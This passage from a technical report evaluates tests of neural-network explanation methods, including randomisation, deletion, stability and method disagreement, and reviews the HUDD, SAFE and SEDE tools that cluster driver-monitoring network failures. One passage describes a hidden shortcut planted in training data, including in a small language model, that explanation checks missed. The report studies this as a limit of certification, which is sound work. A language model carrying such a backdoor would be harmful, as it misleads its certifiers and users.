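In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that pure noise scores extremely well on the randomisation test, because one random pattern never resembles the next. Passing is therefore poor evidence that a heatmap is informative. Failing does not prove that a heatmap is wrong, either. If a network's early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, scrambling the later layers cannot make the lake relevant, so a faithful heatmap should still show it as irrelevant. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on the randomisation test, but they clearly beat the gradient methods in a test that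 covered parts of the images and tracked the network's output.

The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the weight randomisation test, in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. The test can still identify a method that ignores the network, but it should not be used to rank the other methods.

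Researchers have since extended the test to other networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both kinds of randomisation to object detectors, the type of network that would find pedestrians. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses the test to compare small and large image networks. As its title indicates, a larger network does not reliably produce better heatmaps.

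### Deleting what the heatmap marks

A deletion test checks whether the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important affect the output. In an invented example, a pedestrian-detection network gives a frame a score of 0.90. A tester paints the tenth of the pixels ranked highest by the heatmap grey and records the new score. For comparison, the tester then restores the frame and paints a random tenth of the pixels grey.

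| Pixels removed (illustrative) | Pedestrian score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| Top tenth according to the heatmap | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Random tenth | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Removing the marked pixels lowered the score six times as much as removing random ones, so the heatmap probably contains information about what the network responds to in this frame. The comparison with random pixels is essential because a fragile network's score might fall by 0.60 whichever pixels the test removed. The result does not show that the marked pixels belong to the pedestrian or that the heatmap marked everything the network used.

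Comparing the effect of greying out a heatmap's highlighted pixels with that of greying out random ones can be unfair. Heatmaps tend to mark compact areas, while random pixels are scattered, and a network may well recognise a person behind the grey dots. A better control would be a patch of the same size and shape elsewhere in the frame.

A more serious problem is that the network's training images included no streets with grey patches. Its score may fall because the patch removed the evidence or because the image is unlike those used in training, and the test cannot distinguish these causes. The score may also stay high even when the heatmap marks the pedestrian perfectly, because the grey patch then has the pedestrian's outline.

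Testers usually delete parts of the input in steps and plot the network's score against the share removed. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) did this for four networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers, each with an explanation method suited to its design. They summarised each curve by the area under it, which is the average score over the whole deletion, so a lower number is better. For the one vision transformer, they used Attention Rollout, which combines the weights the network uses to pass information between patches of the image. For the other three networks, they used Grad-CAM. The researchers first replaced the deleted pixels with zeros, then repeated the test using pixels from a blurred copy of the image.

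| Network and explanation method | Area with zeros | Area with blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

When the researchers replaced pixels with zeros, the vision transformer's heatmaps looked by far the most faithful of the four. When they blurred the pixels instead, its heatmaps came third, just ahead of the last. The networks and heatmaps were the same in both tests, so the ranking changed only because of how the researchers removed the pixels. They defend zeros for wafers because zero is the value of the empty background, whereas blurring a small cluster of defects may leave enough of it for the network to recognise. That argument is sensible for wafers, but a road scene has no equivalent of an empty background.

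A developer also cannot cite a good deletion score from one inspection task as evidence for another. Jia and colleagues also tried RISE, which covers an image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the network's score for each masked image. On the wafers, RISE scored between 0.09 and 0.13 for every network, better than any method in the table. It has an advantage there because, like the deletion test, it sets pixels to zero. But on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects such as carpets and metal nuts, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks tested with Grad-CAM.

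*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested explanation methods on sensor data from NASA's simulated turbofan engines. The networks read 30 flight cycles of sensor values and predicted how many cycles the engine had left, up to a cap of 125. The researchers then took the 20% of readings that each method ranked most important and replaced them with each sensor's average. The prediction moved by about 36 cycles for Integrated Gradients and about 35 for occlusion, which hides small groups of readings in turn and records the effect. It moved by only 13 for a transformer's attention weights, and the researchers advise against using those weights to identify a faulty sensor.

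This advice would hold even without the deletion scores, because the attention map in this study ranks moments in time and cannot distinguish between sensors. The scores are also not directly comparable, because the attention weights came from a different network. The researchers do not report the effect of deleting readings at random, so it is hard to know how much of the 36-cycle change would have come from deleting any 20% of the readings.

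One way to avoid unnatural inputs is to replace the removed part of the input with realistic data. *GRAIL* (2026) tests explanation methods on heart recordings and two sets of industrial sensor data, scoring each method with both a neutral replacement and a regenerated signal that resembles real data. Using regenerated signals makes the test depend on a second model, the generator, whose uncertainty estimates *GRAIL* found to be unreliable.

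Another remedy is to delete the marked features from all the training data and retrain, so that the network has been trained on inputs with missing features. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than random at identifying important features on ROAR, a 2019 benchmark of this kind. However, the retrained network is not the one the developer wants to certify.

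Measures of faithfulness also need testing. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) starts with an explanation that is perfect by construction, progressively randomises it and checks whether its faithfulness score gets worse. Of the measures the paper compares, only the one it proposes, SURF, passed. The check is simple enough that an assessor could reasonably ask for it whenever a developer presents an unfamiliar faithfulness score.

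### Planting a known cause

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating data for which they know the right answer. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated signals of random noise 150 time steps long and added one pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a random position in each. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. They trained two types of network on these signals, and nearly all the networks classified at least 90% of the test signals correctly. They computed explanations with three attribution methods and checked how well the highest attribution scores coincided with the planted pattern. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

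Many explanations were poor even in this very simple setting. When the two classes differed in wave height, occlusion on one network scored 0.68 for the class with the taller wave and 0.31 for the other. Average scores across all conditions ranged from below zero to 0.75.

The researchers also ran a deletion test on the same explanations. Explanations of the taller or longer class scored better against the planted pattern in seven of eight datasets, but those of the other class scored better on deletion in six of eight. For individual signals, the rank correlation between the two scores averaged between −0.18 and 0.29, depending on the dataset and class, so an explanation that did well in one test was hardly more likely to do well in the other.

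The experiment shows that a good deletion score is weak evidence that an explanation has found the real cause in the data, which is what a maintenance engineer usually wants. It does not show that deletion is useless, because the researchers know what distinguishes the classes but not what the network uses. When a signal jumps to a higher level, for example, a network can recognise the class from the jump alone and ignore the rest of the plateau. An explanation that marks only the jump would then be faithful to the network but score badly against the whole plateau.

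Results on the MVTec photographs were similarly split. Jia and colleagues measured how well each heatmap overlapped with the defect that people had outlined in the image. Of the four networks' own methods, the vision transformer's had the best overlap and the worst deletion score. Overlap with a human outline measures plausibility, as does comparison with radiologists' markings. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* describes a 2022 benchmark on chest X-rays in which all seven heatmap methods located findings significantly less well than radiologists did. Such a result is a good reason not to use a heatmap to locate disease, but it doesn't show whether the heatmap or the network was at fault.

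Researchers can close this gap by building the network by hand, so that they know its computation as well as the data. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a set of such networks that work like the unit tests programmers write for software. All the attribution methods did well on the simplest case, a weighted sum. They had difficulty with networks whose gradients change abruptly, and LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, tended to do worse on strongly non-linear networks because both fit a linear model. These are the clearest failures in this literature, because the network's computation is known and the error can be traced to the explanation method. But hand-built networks have peculiarities, and in one test gradient methods did significantly worse on the hand-built network than on a trained one.

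Planting a known cause in the data is probably the most practical of these tests for a developer of industrial software. A maker of engine monitors could add a known fault signature to real recordings, train a network on them and count how often the explanation identifies the right sensor. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a Python package for testing attribution methods on synthetic time series, makes part of this work easier. The count would apply to faults like the planted ones, but an unexpected fault in service may look quite different.

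### Measuring stability

An engineer would not trust a diagnosis that names a different sensor whenever the signal flickers. One strict measure of stability is the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input:

largest value of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

Here x is the original input, x′ is a slightly altered copy, E gives the explanation of each, and the double bars stand for the size of the difference. If one altered copy differs from the original by 0.02 and its heatmap differs by 0.04, the ratio is 2. If another copy differs by 0.01 and its heatmap by 0.08, the ratio is 8. The tester reports the larger ratio, 8. A lower number means a more stable explanation.

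Testers cannot try every altered copy, so the largest ratio in a sample may be lower than the true maximum. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, suggest taking the upper end of the sampled ratios and adding a statistical margin. The result also depends on how the tester measures distance, so two suppliers' figures are comparable only if both suppliers used the same scale.

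Many studies use a simpler measure, which is how similar explanations remain after a small disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues added noise equal to 5% of each sensor's normal variation. The rank correlation between the old and new explanations was about 0.98 for all three methods, including the attention weights that did so badly under deletion. Jia and colleagues similarly found that DenseNet's heatmaps of the wafers had a median similarity of about 0.99 after small rotations, shifts and noise, but the worst score in the deletion test that used zeros. These heatmaps tended to highlight much the same region of the wafer wherever the defects were.

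An explanation can easily be stable without being correct. A heatmap that never changes has a perfect stability ratio of zero. A change can also be correct, for instance when the heatmap follows a defect that has moved. *LiteInception* (2026), on fault diagnosis for light aircraft, treats explanations that stay the same under noise as a possible sign that they reflect statistical bias in the data. An assessor could interpret a stability score only after seeing evidence of faithfulness, and would need to know which input changes should not affect the explanation.

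Retraining is a harder test than noise. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network on the same engines from a different random start, the rank correlation between the two networks' explanations was only 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a similar problem for SHAP, where different types of model make the same predictions but weight the features differently.

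If explanations differ between two networks that give the same answer, the method may not be at fault, because the networks can rely on different sensors and a faithful explanation should show that. Either way, the evidence applies only to the trained network and explanation method tested. If the developer retrains the network, the explanation tests have to start again, as does the count of failure-free demands that Zhao and colleagues propose.

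Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated, so good scores are stronger evidence when someone independent of the developer has run the tests on the final network.

### When methods disagree

Developers who try several explanation methods often get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output.

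The researchers turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. Feature agreement, for instance, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both. They applied the measures to six explanation methods on four datasets covering criminal records, credit, news and photographs.

On the news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

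Some of the higher agreement scores are less reassuring than they seem. The criminal-records data had only seven features, and the researchers compared each method's top five. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6 even if one method chose at random.

The researchers then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. No safety engineers took part, and a safety team might have a stricter procedure. But that procedure would need a principle for choosing between explanations, and the researchers found none in use.

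*GRANITE* (2026) describes two main sources of the disagreement: how methods divide credit among features that act together, and how they treat correlated features. Suppose an engine's temperature and pressure usually rise together, but the network reads only the temperature. One version of SHAP gives pressure no credit, because the network ignores it. Another gives it some, because pressure helps predict the temperature. Both are correct, but they measure different things. An engineer who wants to know whether a broken pressure sensor could cause errors in the network's output needs the first version, and should choose it before seeing the results.

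Some developers check explanations by looking for agreement between methods. For each type of fault, *LiteInception* averages the results of four attribution methods over 30 correctly diagnosed cases and treats as reliable only the sensors that all four rank in their top five. This should remove some of the mistakes peculiar to one method. But such agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods, because many attribution methods share the same mathematics. Krishna and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input, so the two would probably also share errors. The check also leaves out misdiagnosed cases, which are the ones a safety engineer most needs to understand.

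*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that developers report at least one randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, along with the known weaknesses of the chosen method. For engine maintenance, Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the prediction error, a deletion curve and the agreement after retraining. Given the wafer results, an assessor should also ask what replaced the deleted data and whether the ranking holds with a different replacement.

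### Whether tests of predictions could be enough

Explanations are hard to verify, but Shakhovska and colleagues argue that, for one class of faults, testing a network's predictions more thoroughly cannot replace them in the safety case. They propose that a system should hold two certificates, each a measurement with a pass mark.

The prediction certificate uses conformal prediction, in which the system outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single label. The developer uses held-out data to make the sets large enough to contain the right label 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of new cases in which the set contains the right label, and the researchers require coverage of at least 88%.

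The explanation certificate compares the network's overall pattern of feature importance with a reference pattern. The measure, S, is 0 when the two patterns have the same proportions and grows as they diverge. The limit for S is 0.20. The researchers call the range of operating conditions in which both certificates hold the "competence envelope".

Their main result, the separation theorem, rests on a simple construction. Imagine two engine monitors that are identical except for one input, v, which is zero in all the certification data. It might be a sensor channel that becomes active only in severe icing. The first monitor ignores v, and the second multiplies it by a large weight W:

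second score = first score + W × v

Because v is always zero during certification, the two monitors give the same outputs, so their accuracy, confidence, coverage and any other statistic computed from the inputs, labels and outputs are identical. When the channel becomes active in service, the second monitor fails. By the theorem, such a pair exists for any chosen difference in explanation and any loss of accuracy below 50 percentage points. In a numerical example, accuracy fell from 82% to 41%, although the two monitors had identical results on every prediction test. A second theorem extends the result to inputs that are almost always zero, where the monitors' results on the prediction tests differ only slightly.

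The mathematics is sound, and the fault is realistic. Like the lorry beside the runway, it is a shortcut that the test data happen not to expose. But the theorem covers only tests on the certification data, which is less than the paper's title suggests. A tester who switched on the icing channel could catch the fault without using an explanation. The theorem also shows that the evidence has to come from something other than the network's predictions on those data, such as its weights or internal signals, and an explanation method is only one way to obtain it. The explanation certificate also needs a trustworthy reference, because if the first version of a network already has the fault, comparing later versions with it will not reveal the fault. In this report's terms, S measures a form of stability, and a low S does not establish that the explanation is faithful.

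The experiments partly support the argument. The researchers trained simple text classifiers to predict which messages from Telegram war-reporting channels people would forward widely. As the news changed over the months, coverage fell from 93% to 82%, while S barely changed. When they cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300, S rose from 0.13 to 0.33 and coverage stayed above 90%. The two certificates therefore failed under different conditions. However, ordinary accuracy also fell from 87% to 72% with the smaller training set, so a developer would have noticed the problem without an explanation.

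A more informative experiment planted a hidden shortcut in the training data. At the strongest setting, the shortcut misled the classifier in 88% of cases, compared with 28% at the start. Coverage stayed at 90%, and accuracy on data containing the shortcut rose from 73% to 89%, so the prediction tests made the compromised classifier look better. S rose from 0.10 to 0.18, a useful warning for anyone watching the trend, but it stayed below the limit of 0.20, so the classifier would have kept its explanation certificate.

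The explanation check did not detect the fault in a small language model. The shortcut worked in 99% of cases once a fifth of one class of training examples contained it, while coverage remained between 88% and 90%. The researchers had computed the explanations on clean text that never contained the shortcut, so the explanations did not reveal it. They report this as a limit of their method. Large neural networks, unlike the simple classifiers, have no short list of weights that an engineer can read directly, and an explanation of their behaviour usually depends on the inputs chosen. A developer who tests explanations only on the data used to test predictions can therefore miss the same fault in both tests.

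## Case studies that use explanations to find causes of failure

An explanation can accurately describe what a network computes without helping an engineer fix it. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg have studied this problem with IEE, which makes sensing systems for cars. IEE is developing driver-monitoring cameras that use neural networks to judge where the driver is looking or whether their eyes are closed. When a network makes mistakes in testing, engineers look through the images it got wrong for a common feature, such as a shadow across the face. Under car safety standards, engineers are expected to identify these conditions, but the search is slow, and they can easily miss a cause that appears in only a few images.

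The group has built three tools for this work, called HUDD, SAFE and SEDE. All three sort failing images into failure clusters.

### How HUDD builds a cluster

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) describe HUDD in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. They assume that if a network fails on two images for the same reason, the same neurons should have contributed to both wrong outputs.

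Engineers first test the network on labelled images and keep those it gets wrong, which for the gaze network were 5,371 of 132,630. Layer-wise relevance propagation then calculates how much each neuron contributed to each wrong output. The results for one layer form a heatmap, a grid of numbers that nobody has to look at. In one layer of the gaze network, the grid has 169 × 256 entries, or about 43,000. The researchers use inner layers because these tend to filter out irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the background.

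HUDD then measures how far apart each pair of heatmaps is:

distance(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …]

Here a₁ and b₁ are the first neuron's contributions for images a and b, and so on through the layer. In a hypothetical layer with three neurons, two images with heatmaps (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.0) are 0.1 apart. A third image with the heatmap (0.1, 0.1, 0.6) is 1.0 away from the first, so it probably belongs in a different cluster.

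Each image starts as its own cluster. The software repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. It keeps the number of clusters beyond which adding more would hardly make them tighter. It does this for each layer and keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters.

Next, engineers look at a few of the original images from each cluster and identify what they share. In two of the gaze network's clusters, the pupil was barely visible. In two others, the eye was looking almost exactly along the boundary between two of the directions the network had to distinguish. A fifth cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead. The network could choose among eight directions, such as "top left" and "middle right", but not straight ahead, so it had no correct answer to give. The cluster made this omission easy to see. Retraining on more images cannot fix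 it, because someone has to add the missing direction to the specification.

For faults that retraining can repair, engineers collect a large set of new, unlabelled images. HUDD selects those whose heatmaps are closest to a cluster, up to a limit:

images for a cluster = test images × 0.3 × error rate × the cluster's share of all failures

The factor of 0.3 reflects how much labelling the developer can do. For the gaze network, the limit is about 1,610 images, so a cluster with a tenth of the failures gets about 161. After engineers label the selected images, the software duplicates images from the smaller clusters until every cluster has the same number, which gives rare causes as much weight as common ones. It then retrains the network on the old and new images together.

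### What the clusters contained

Fahmy and colleagues tried HUDD on six networks.

| Task | Source of test images | Accuracy | Failures | Clusters | Share of failures to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Third-party eye simulator | 96.0% | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% |
| Open or closed eyes | Third-party eye simulator | 88.0% | 506 | 14 | 13.8% |
| Head pose | IEE's simulator | 44.1% | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% |
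| Facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth | IEE's simulator | 45.0% | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% |
| Traffic signs | Public photographs | 81.7% | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% |
| Whether a person wears glasses | Public photographs | 84.1% | 838 | 14 | 8.4% |

The first four tasks come from systems under development at IEE, which also supplied one of the simulators. None of the images came from IEE's cameras. The head-pose and landmark networks failed on more than half of their test images, partly because the researchers had trained them on six simulated faces and tested them on a seventh. Networks this inaccurate are far from ready for a production car, and their failures may be easier to sort than the few that remain in a mature product.

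The last column assumes that an engineer looks at five images per cluster. For the gaze network, that is 80 images out of 5,371. The saving in viewing time is smaller than it seems, because HUDD can also play a cluster as an animation at 100 images a minute, fast enough for an engineer to watch all the gaze failures in less than an hour. Noticing a pattern in unsorted images is harder than watching them, and the researchers left measuring the time saved to a future user study.

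They judged the quality of the clusters from the simulators' settings. A simulator records the head angle, the lighting and so on for every image it makes, so the researchers could calculate how much less a setting varied inside a cluster:

reduction = 1 − (variance within the cluster ÷ variance across all failing images)

If the variance of the head angle is 400 across all failures and 40 within a cluster, the variance is reduced by 90%. For the gaze and head-pose networks, every cluster had at least one setting whose variance was reduced by 50% or more. The same was true of 96% of clusters for the landmark network and 57% for the network that detects closed eyes.

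Images can share a setting that has nothing to do with the failure. The researchers therefore listed "unsafe values" in advance, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two directions or a head turned so far that part of the face is hidden. A cluster passed if one of the listed settings had a reduction of at least 50% and an average close to an unsafe value. Between 57% and 88% of clusters passed, depending on the network.

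This pass mark is generous because half of all possible angles qualify. The boundaries between gaze directions are 45 degrees apart, and an average counts as close if it is within about 11 degrees of one. The researchers also did not report how many clusters would have passed if they had grouped the images without heatmaps, so although the percentages show that the clusters are orderly, they do not show that the heatmaps are the reason.

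Some of the clusters that failed this test may be the most useful. Two clusters of head-pose failures contained faces with visible white teeth, which stand out in a grey picture and did not appear in any training image. The researchers had not listed teeth as a possible cause, and safety engineers most want such a tool to find causes that nobody expected. However, the researchers did not close the mouths and run the network again to confirm that teeth caused the failures.

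### Clustering without access to the network

HUDD needs access to the network's internals and a relevance calculation adapted to each type of layer. Companies often buy networks that they cannot modify. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) developed SAFE for such cases in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering*.

SAFE passes each failing image through a different network, VGG16, which was already trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs. It takes 512 numbers from near the end of VGG16 as a description of the image and compresses them to 256. It then groups the descriptions with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. DBSCAN picks out images with enough close neighbours, then clusters those that are near each other, along with their neighbours. The clusters can have any shape, whereas HUDD's method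 favours compact ones.

DBSCAN treats images in sparse regions as noise and leaves them out of every cluster. In an example from the paper, ten failing images show an eye in an unusual position. If the algorithm requires ten neighbours or fewer, these images form a cluster; otherwise it discards them. The software chooses the threshold automatically, and the researchers expect it to rarely exceed ten. A rare failure can be as harmful as a common one, so an engineer using SAFE should also look through the discarded images.

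The researchers repeated the comparison with unsafe values for three networks. They also counted how many of the listed values appeared in at least one cluster. They trained each network ten times for SAFE and reported the median, but ran HUDD only once because it is slow.

| Network | Clusters that match an unsafe value, HUDD | Same, SAFE | Unsafe values found, HUDD | Same, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
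| Gaze direction | 86% | 86% | 71% | 92% |
| Open or closed eyes | 57% | 100% | 50% | 64% |
| Head pose | 88% | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The HUDD paper concluded that HUDD identified all the distinct causes of error, but by the newer measure it missed between 29% and 50% of the listed causes. Some of these omissions are probably harmless. For the network that detects closed eyes, most of the missing values concern gaze direction, which has little to do with whether an eye is closed.

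SAFE also needs much less time and storage than HUDD. It took at most three and a half minutes to extract its descriptions from a set of new images, whereas HUDD took up to 65 minutes to compute heatmaps. For the gaze network, SAFE's descriptions occupied 74 megabytes and HUDD's heatmaps about 79 gigabytes.

SAFE shows which kinds of image the network under test gets wrong, which may be all an engineer needs to identify triggering conditions under ISO 21448. It does not examine the network's internals, so it cannot explain how the network reached a wrong answer. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the condition the engineer sees in a cluster causes the failure, not whether a heatmap is faithful to the network.

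SAFE's results weaken HUDD's evidence that heatmaps are useful. SAFE does not use heatmaps, but its clusters were at least as good as HUDD's on every measure in the table. However, SAFE also uses a different clustering algorithm, which may account for part of its advantage.

The two tools also found different numbers of clusters. For the network that detects glasses, HUDD found 14 and SAFE found two. The counts were 20 and nine for traffic signs, and 14 and 26 for closed eyes. If clusters and causes matched one to one, the two tools' counts should be similar. The traffic sign and glasses images are real photographs without simulator settings, so the data can't show which tool's count is closer to the truth. An engineer should not cite the number of clusters in a safety case as the number of ways the network can fail.

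### Who judged the clusters

In practice, a person has to be able to recognize the cause by looking at a few images. Attaoui and colleagues tested this with 19 doctoral students. Each student saw three sets of 5, 10 and 15 images, every set from a different cluster, and ticked on a prepared list what the images had in common. The students were right in 89% of cases with 5 images, 84% with 10 and 74% with 15. With so few participants, the decline could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that larger sets are more tiring and more likely to contain an image that doesn't belong.

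The result supports the assumption that five images per cluster are enough, but the students' task was easier than an engineer's. The students chose from a list that included the right answer, whereas an engineer has no list and may face a cause, like the white teeth, that nobody would have thought to include. The students also had to identify only what the images shared, not whether it had caused the failure. No comparison group looked at unsorted failures, so the experiment does not show how much the clusters helped.

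IEE's own staff gave their opinion less formally. The researchers write that company experts, including safety engineers and chief technology officers, confirmed the quality and usefulness of the results over several technical and management meetings. These are the right people to ask, but the paper does not report what they examined, whether they found any cause they did not already know, or whether any of them disagreed. The researchers attribute the lack of a proper user study to a shortage of suitable people, since safety experts generally have no training in neural networks and neural network experts typically know little about safety. The same shortage would make the tools harder to use in a company.

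Fahmy, Pastore and their colleague Lionel Briand co-wrote the papers on all three tools, and an IEE employee co-wrote the SEDE paper. The people who built the tools therefore also chose the networks, the lists of unsafe values and the pass marks. They have published the software and most of the data, so another company could repeat the tests on its own failures.

### From a cluster to a written condition

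Even with a good cluster, an engineer might notice that every head is turned to the left and miss that the light always comes from the same side. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, propose SEDE, which writes the condition down as a rule. It starts with real photographs on which the network fails and clusters them with HUDD. For each cluster, it then searches a simulator three times:

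1. The first search looks for 25 varied images whose heatmaps resemble those in the cluster.
2. The second looks for an image close to each of these on which the network fails.
3. The third looks for an image as close as possible to each failing one that the network gets right.

All three are evolutionary searches. The software starts with a set of simulator settings, combines and alters them, keeps the ones that come closest to the target, and repeats this 100 times. The searches took about 80 hours on average with a simpler simulator and 400 hours with a more realistic one.

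SEDE gives the settings of the failing and passing images to PART, an algorithm that learns if-then rules. In an example from the paper, the network fails if the head is turned more than about 50 degrees to one side, or if it is turned more than 30 degrees and tilted more than 60. An engineer can estimate how often drivers hold their heads like this, which is much harder to do from a folder of similar pictures. The rule also has roughly the form of a triggering condition in ISO 21448.

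The researchers tested SEDE on one landmark network and two head-pose networks. They trained all three on images from IEE's simulators, then fine-tuned them on real photographs. IEE supplied the landmark photographs, which are private. The head-pose photographs came from a public collection in which only two people sat close enough to the camera to resemble a driver. The researchers used one person's photographs for training and the other's for testing, so the head-pose results on real images are based on a single person's face.

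HUDD formed 31 clusters from the real failures, and SEDE produced rules for 26 of them. The search found no simulated images that belonged to four of the other clusters. For the fifth, it found none on which the network failed, possibly because jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw, caused the real failures. To test each rule, the researchers generated 500 new images that satisfied it.

| Network | Accuracy on random simulated images | Accuracy on images that satisfy a rule |
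|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head pose, more realistic simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Facial landmarks | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

For 25 of the 26 rules, accuracy was significantly lower than on random images, but some rules are much more useful than others. When accuracy falls from 87% to 6%, the rule describes a condition in which the network almost always fails, and a carmaker could switch the function off in that condition or add another sensor. A rule for which accuracy falls only from 87% to 80% is much less useful to an engineer.

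This test used only simulated images, and accuracy on them was a poor guide to accuracy on real ones. The head-pose network was right on 87% of simulated images but only 52% of real photographs, while the landmark network was right on 43% of simulated images and 80% of real ones. A network can evidently fail on real faces for reasons the simulator does not reproduce, and on simulated faces for reasons that do not matter in a car. The researchers showed that their rules describe where a network fails in simulation, but they did not check whether it also fails on new photographs of people who meet the same conditions. This check would have been fairly simple for head angles, since the public collection records the angle of every head.

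SEDE also uses heatmaps to match simulated images to the real cluster, counting a simulated image as a member if its heatmap is close enough to the cluster's centre. For one head-pose network, SEDE's images were on average 81% closer to the centre than other simulated images on which the network failed, which is a strong resemblance. For the landmark network, they were only 25% closer, so the rules for that network may describe failures somewhat different from those in the photographs.

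### Planted failures and 99 ways to cluster

Nobody can be certain what caused a natural failure. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by causing the failures themselves, much as the laboratory tests plant a known pattern in a signal.

They took images that a network had processed correctly and altered them until it failed. There were nine kinds of alteration:

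- a hand in front of the face, a mask, sunglasses or ordinary glasses
- noise, blur, darkness or a change of scale, as a faulty or badly adjusted camera might produce
- an everyday object on the rear seat, such as a washing machine, that the network had never seen in training

Since the network had been right before the alteration, the researchers could be confident that the alteration caused the failure. They mixed these images with natural failures and tried to recover the groups.

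The case studies used six networks. Four relate to IEE's projects and process simulated images, including one that detects a child left alone in a car. The other two process real road images, to predict a steering angle and to locate other cars. In the child-detection task, an engineer might learn from a cluster that the network often fails when there is a bag in a child seat. This error leads to a false alarm, which is annoying but not dangerous. The developer could retrain the network with more such images or, if that did not work, add a radar sensor.

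The researchers compared 99 processing pipelines. Each used one of 11 ways to describe an image, then one of two compression methods or neither, and then one of three clustering algorithms. Eight of the 11 ways to describe an image used one of four pretrained networks, either unchanged or with further training on the task's own images. One used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them, and two used heatmaps. The researchers left out HUDD's original clustering algorithm because it had done badly in a preliminary trial on the head-pose network.

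Purity is the share of a cluster's images that belong to its most common planted cause. If 18 of a cluster's 20 images have masks, its purity is 90%. Coverage is the share of planted causes that make up the majority of at least one cluster.

The best pipeline combined a pretrained network with DBSCAN and UMAP, a compression method designed to keep similar images close together. The best pipelines reached an average purity of 94.3% and an average coverage of 96.7%. Pipelines with fine-tuned networks tended to produce less pure clusters. If an engineer looks at five random images from a cluster with 94.3% purity, there is about a 75% chance that all five share the same cause (0.943⁵), and about a 25% chance that at least one is misleading.

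These results also held when some causes accounted for less than 10% of the failing images, which is encouraging because engineers are most likely to overlook rare causes. But 10% of a large set can still be hundreds of images, and a density-based algorithm needs several similar images to form a cluster. It would probably miss a cause that produced only one or two failures in testing, as well as any condition that the test set did not contain.

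Of the 99 pipelines, 18 were based on heatmaps, but the best-performing one was not. For these planted failures, a general description of the image's appearance was more useful than information from inside the failing network. The choice of failures may explain this, because a heavy blur, a dark image and a drawn mask are easy to tell apart by appearance, which a pretrained image network describes well. Heatmaps might work better for subtler failures, in which the images look different but disturb the network in the same way.

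Attaoui and colleagues also ran a comparison on natural failures for the gaze, closed-eye and head-pose networks. They again had to assume the causes, mostly from settings close to a boundary between two classes. They acknowledge that this prevents an accurate assessment, because people may notice only part of what natural failures have in common and some failures result from a combination of settings. The purity and coverage figures therefore apply to conspicuous disturbances. An engineer investigating the remaining failures of a well-trained network should expect less tidy clusters.

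### Whether a better network proves the explanation right

All three tools also select or generate images for retraining, and accuracy usually rises afterwards. This rise alone does not show that the clusters identified the real causes. For HUDD and SAFE, the researchers compared the results with those from retraining on new images chosen at random. The random set was the same size as HUDD's, so both required the same amount of labelling.

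| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
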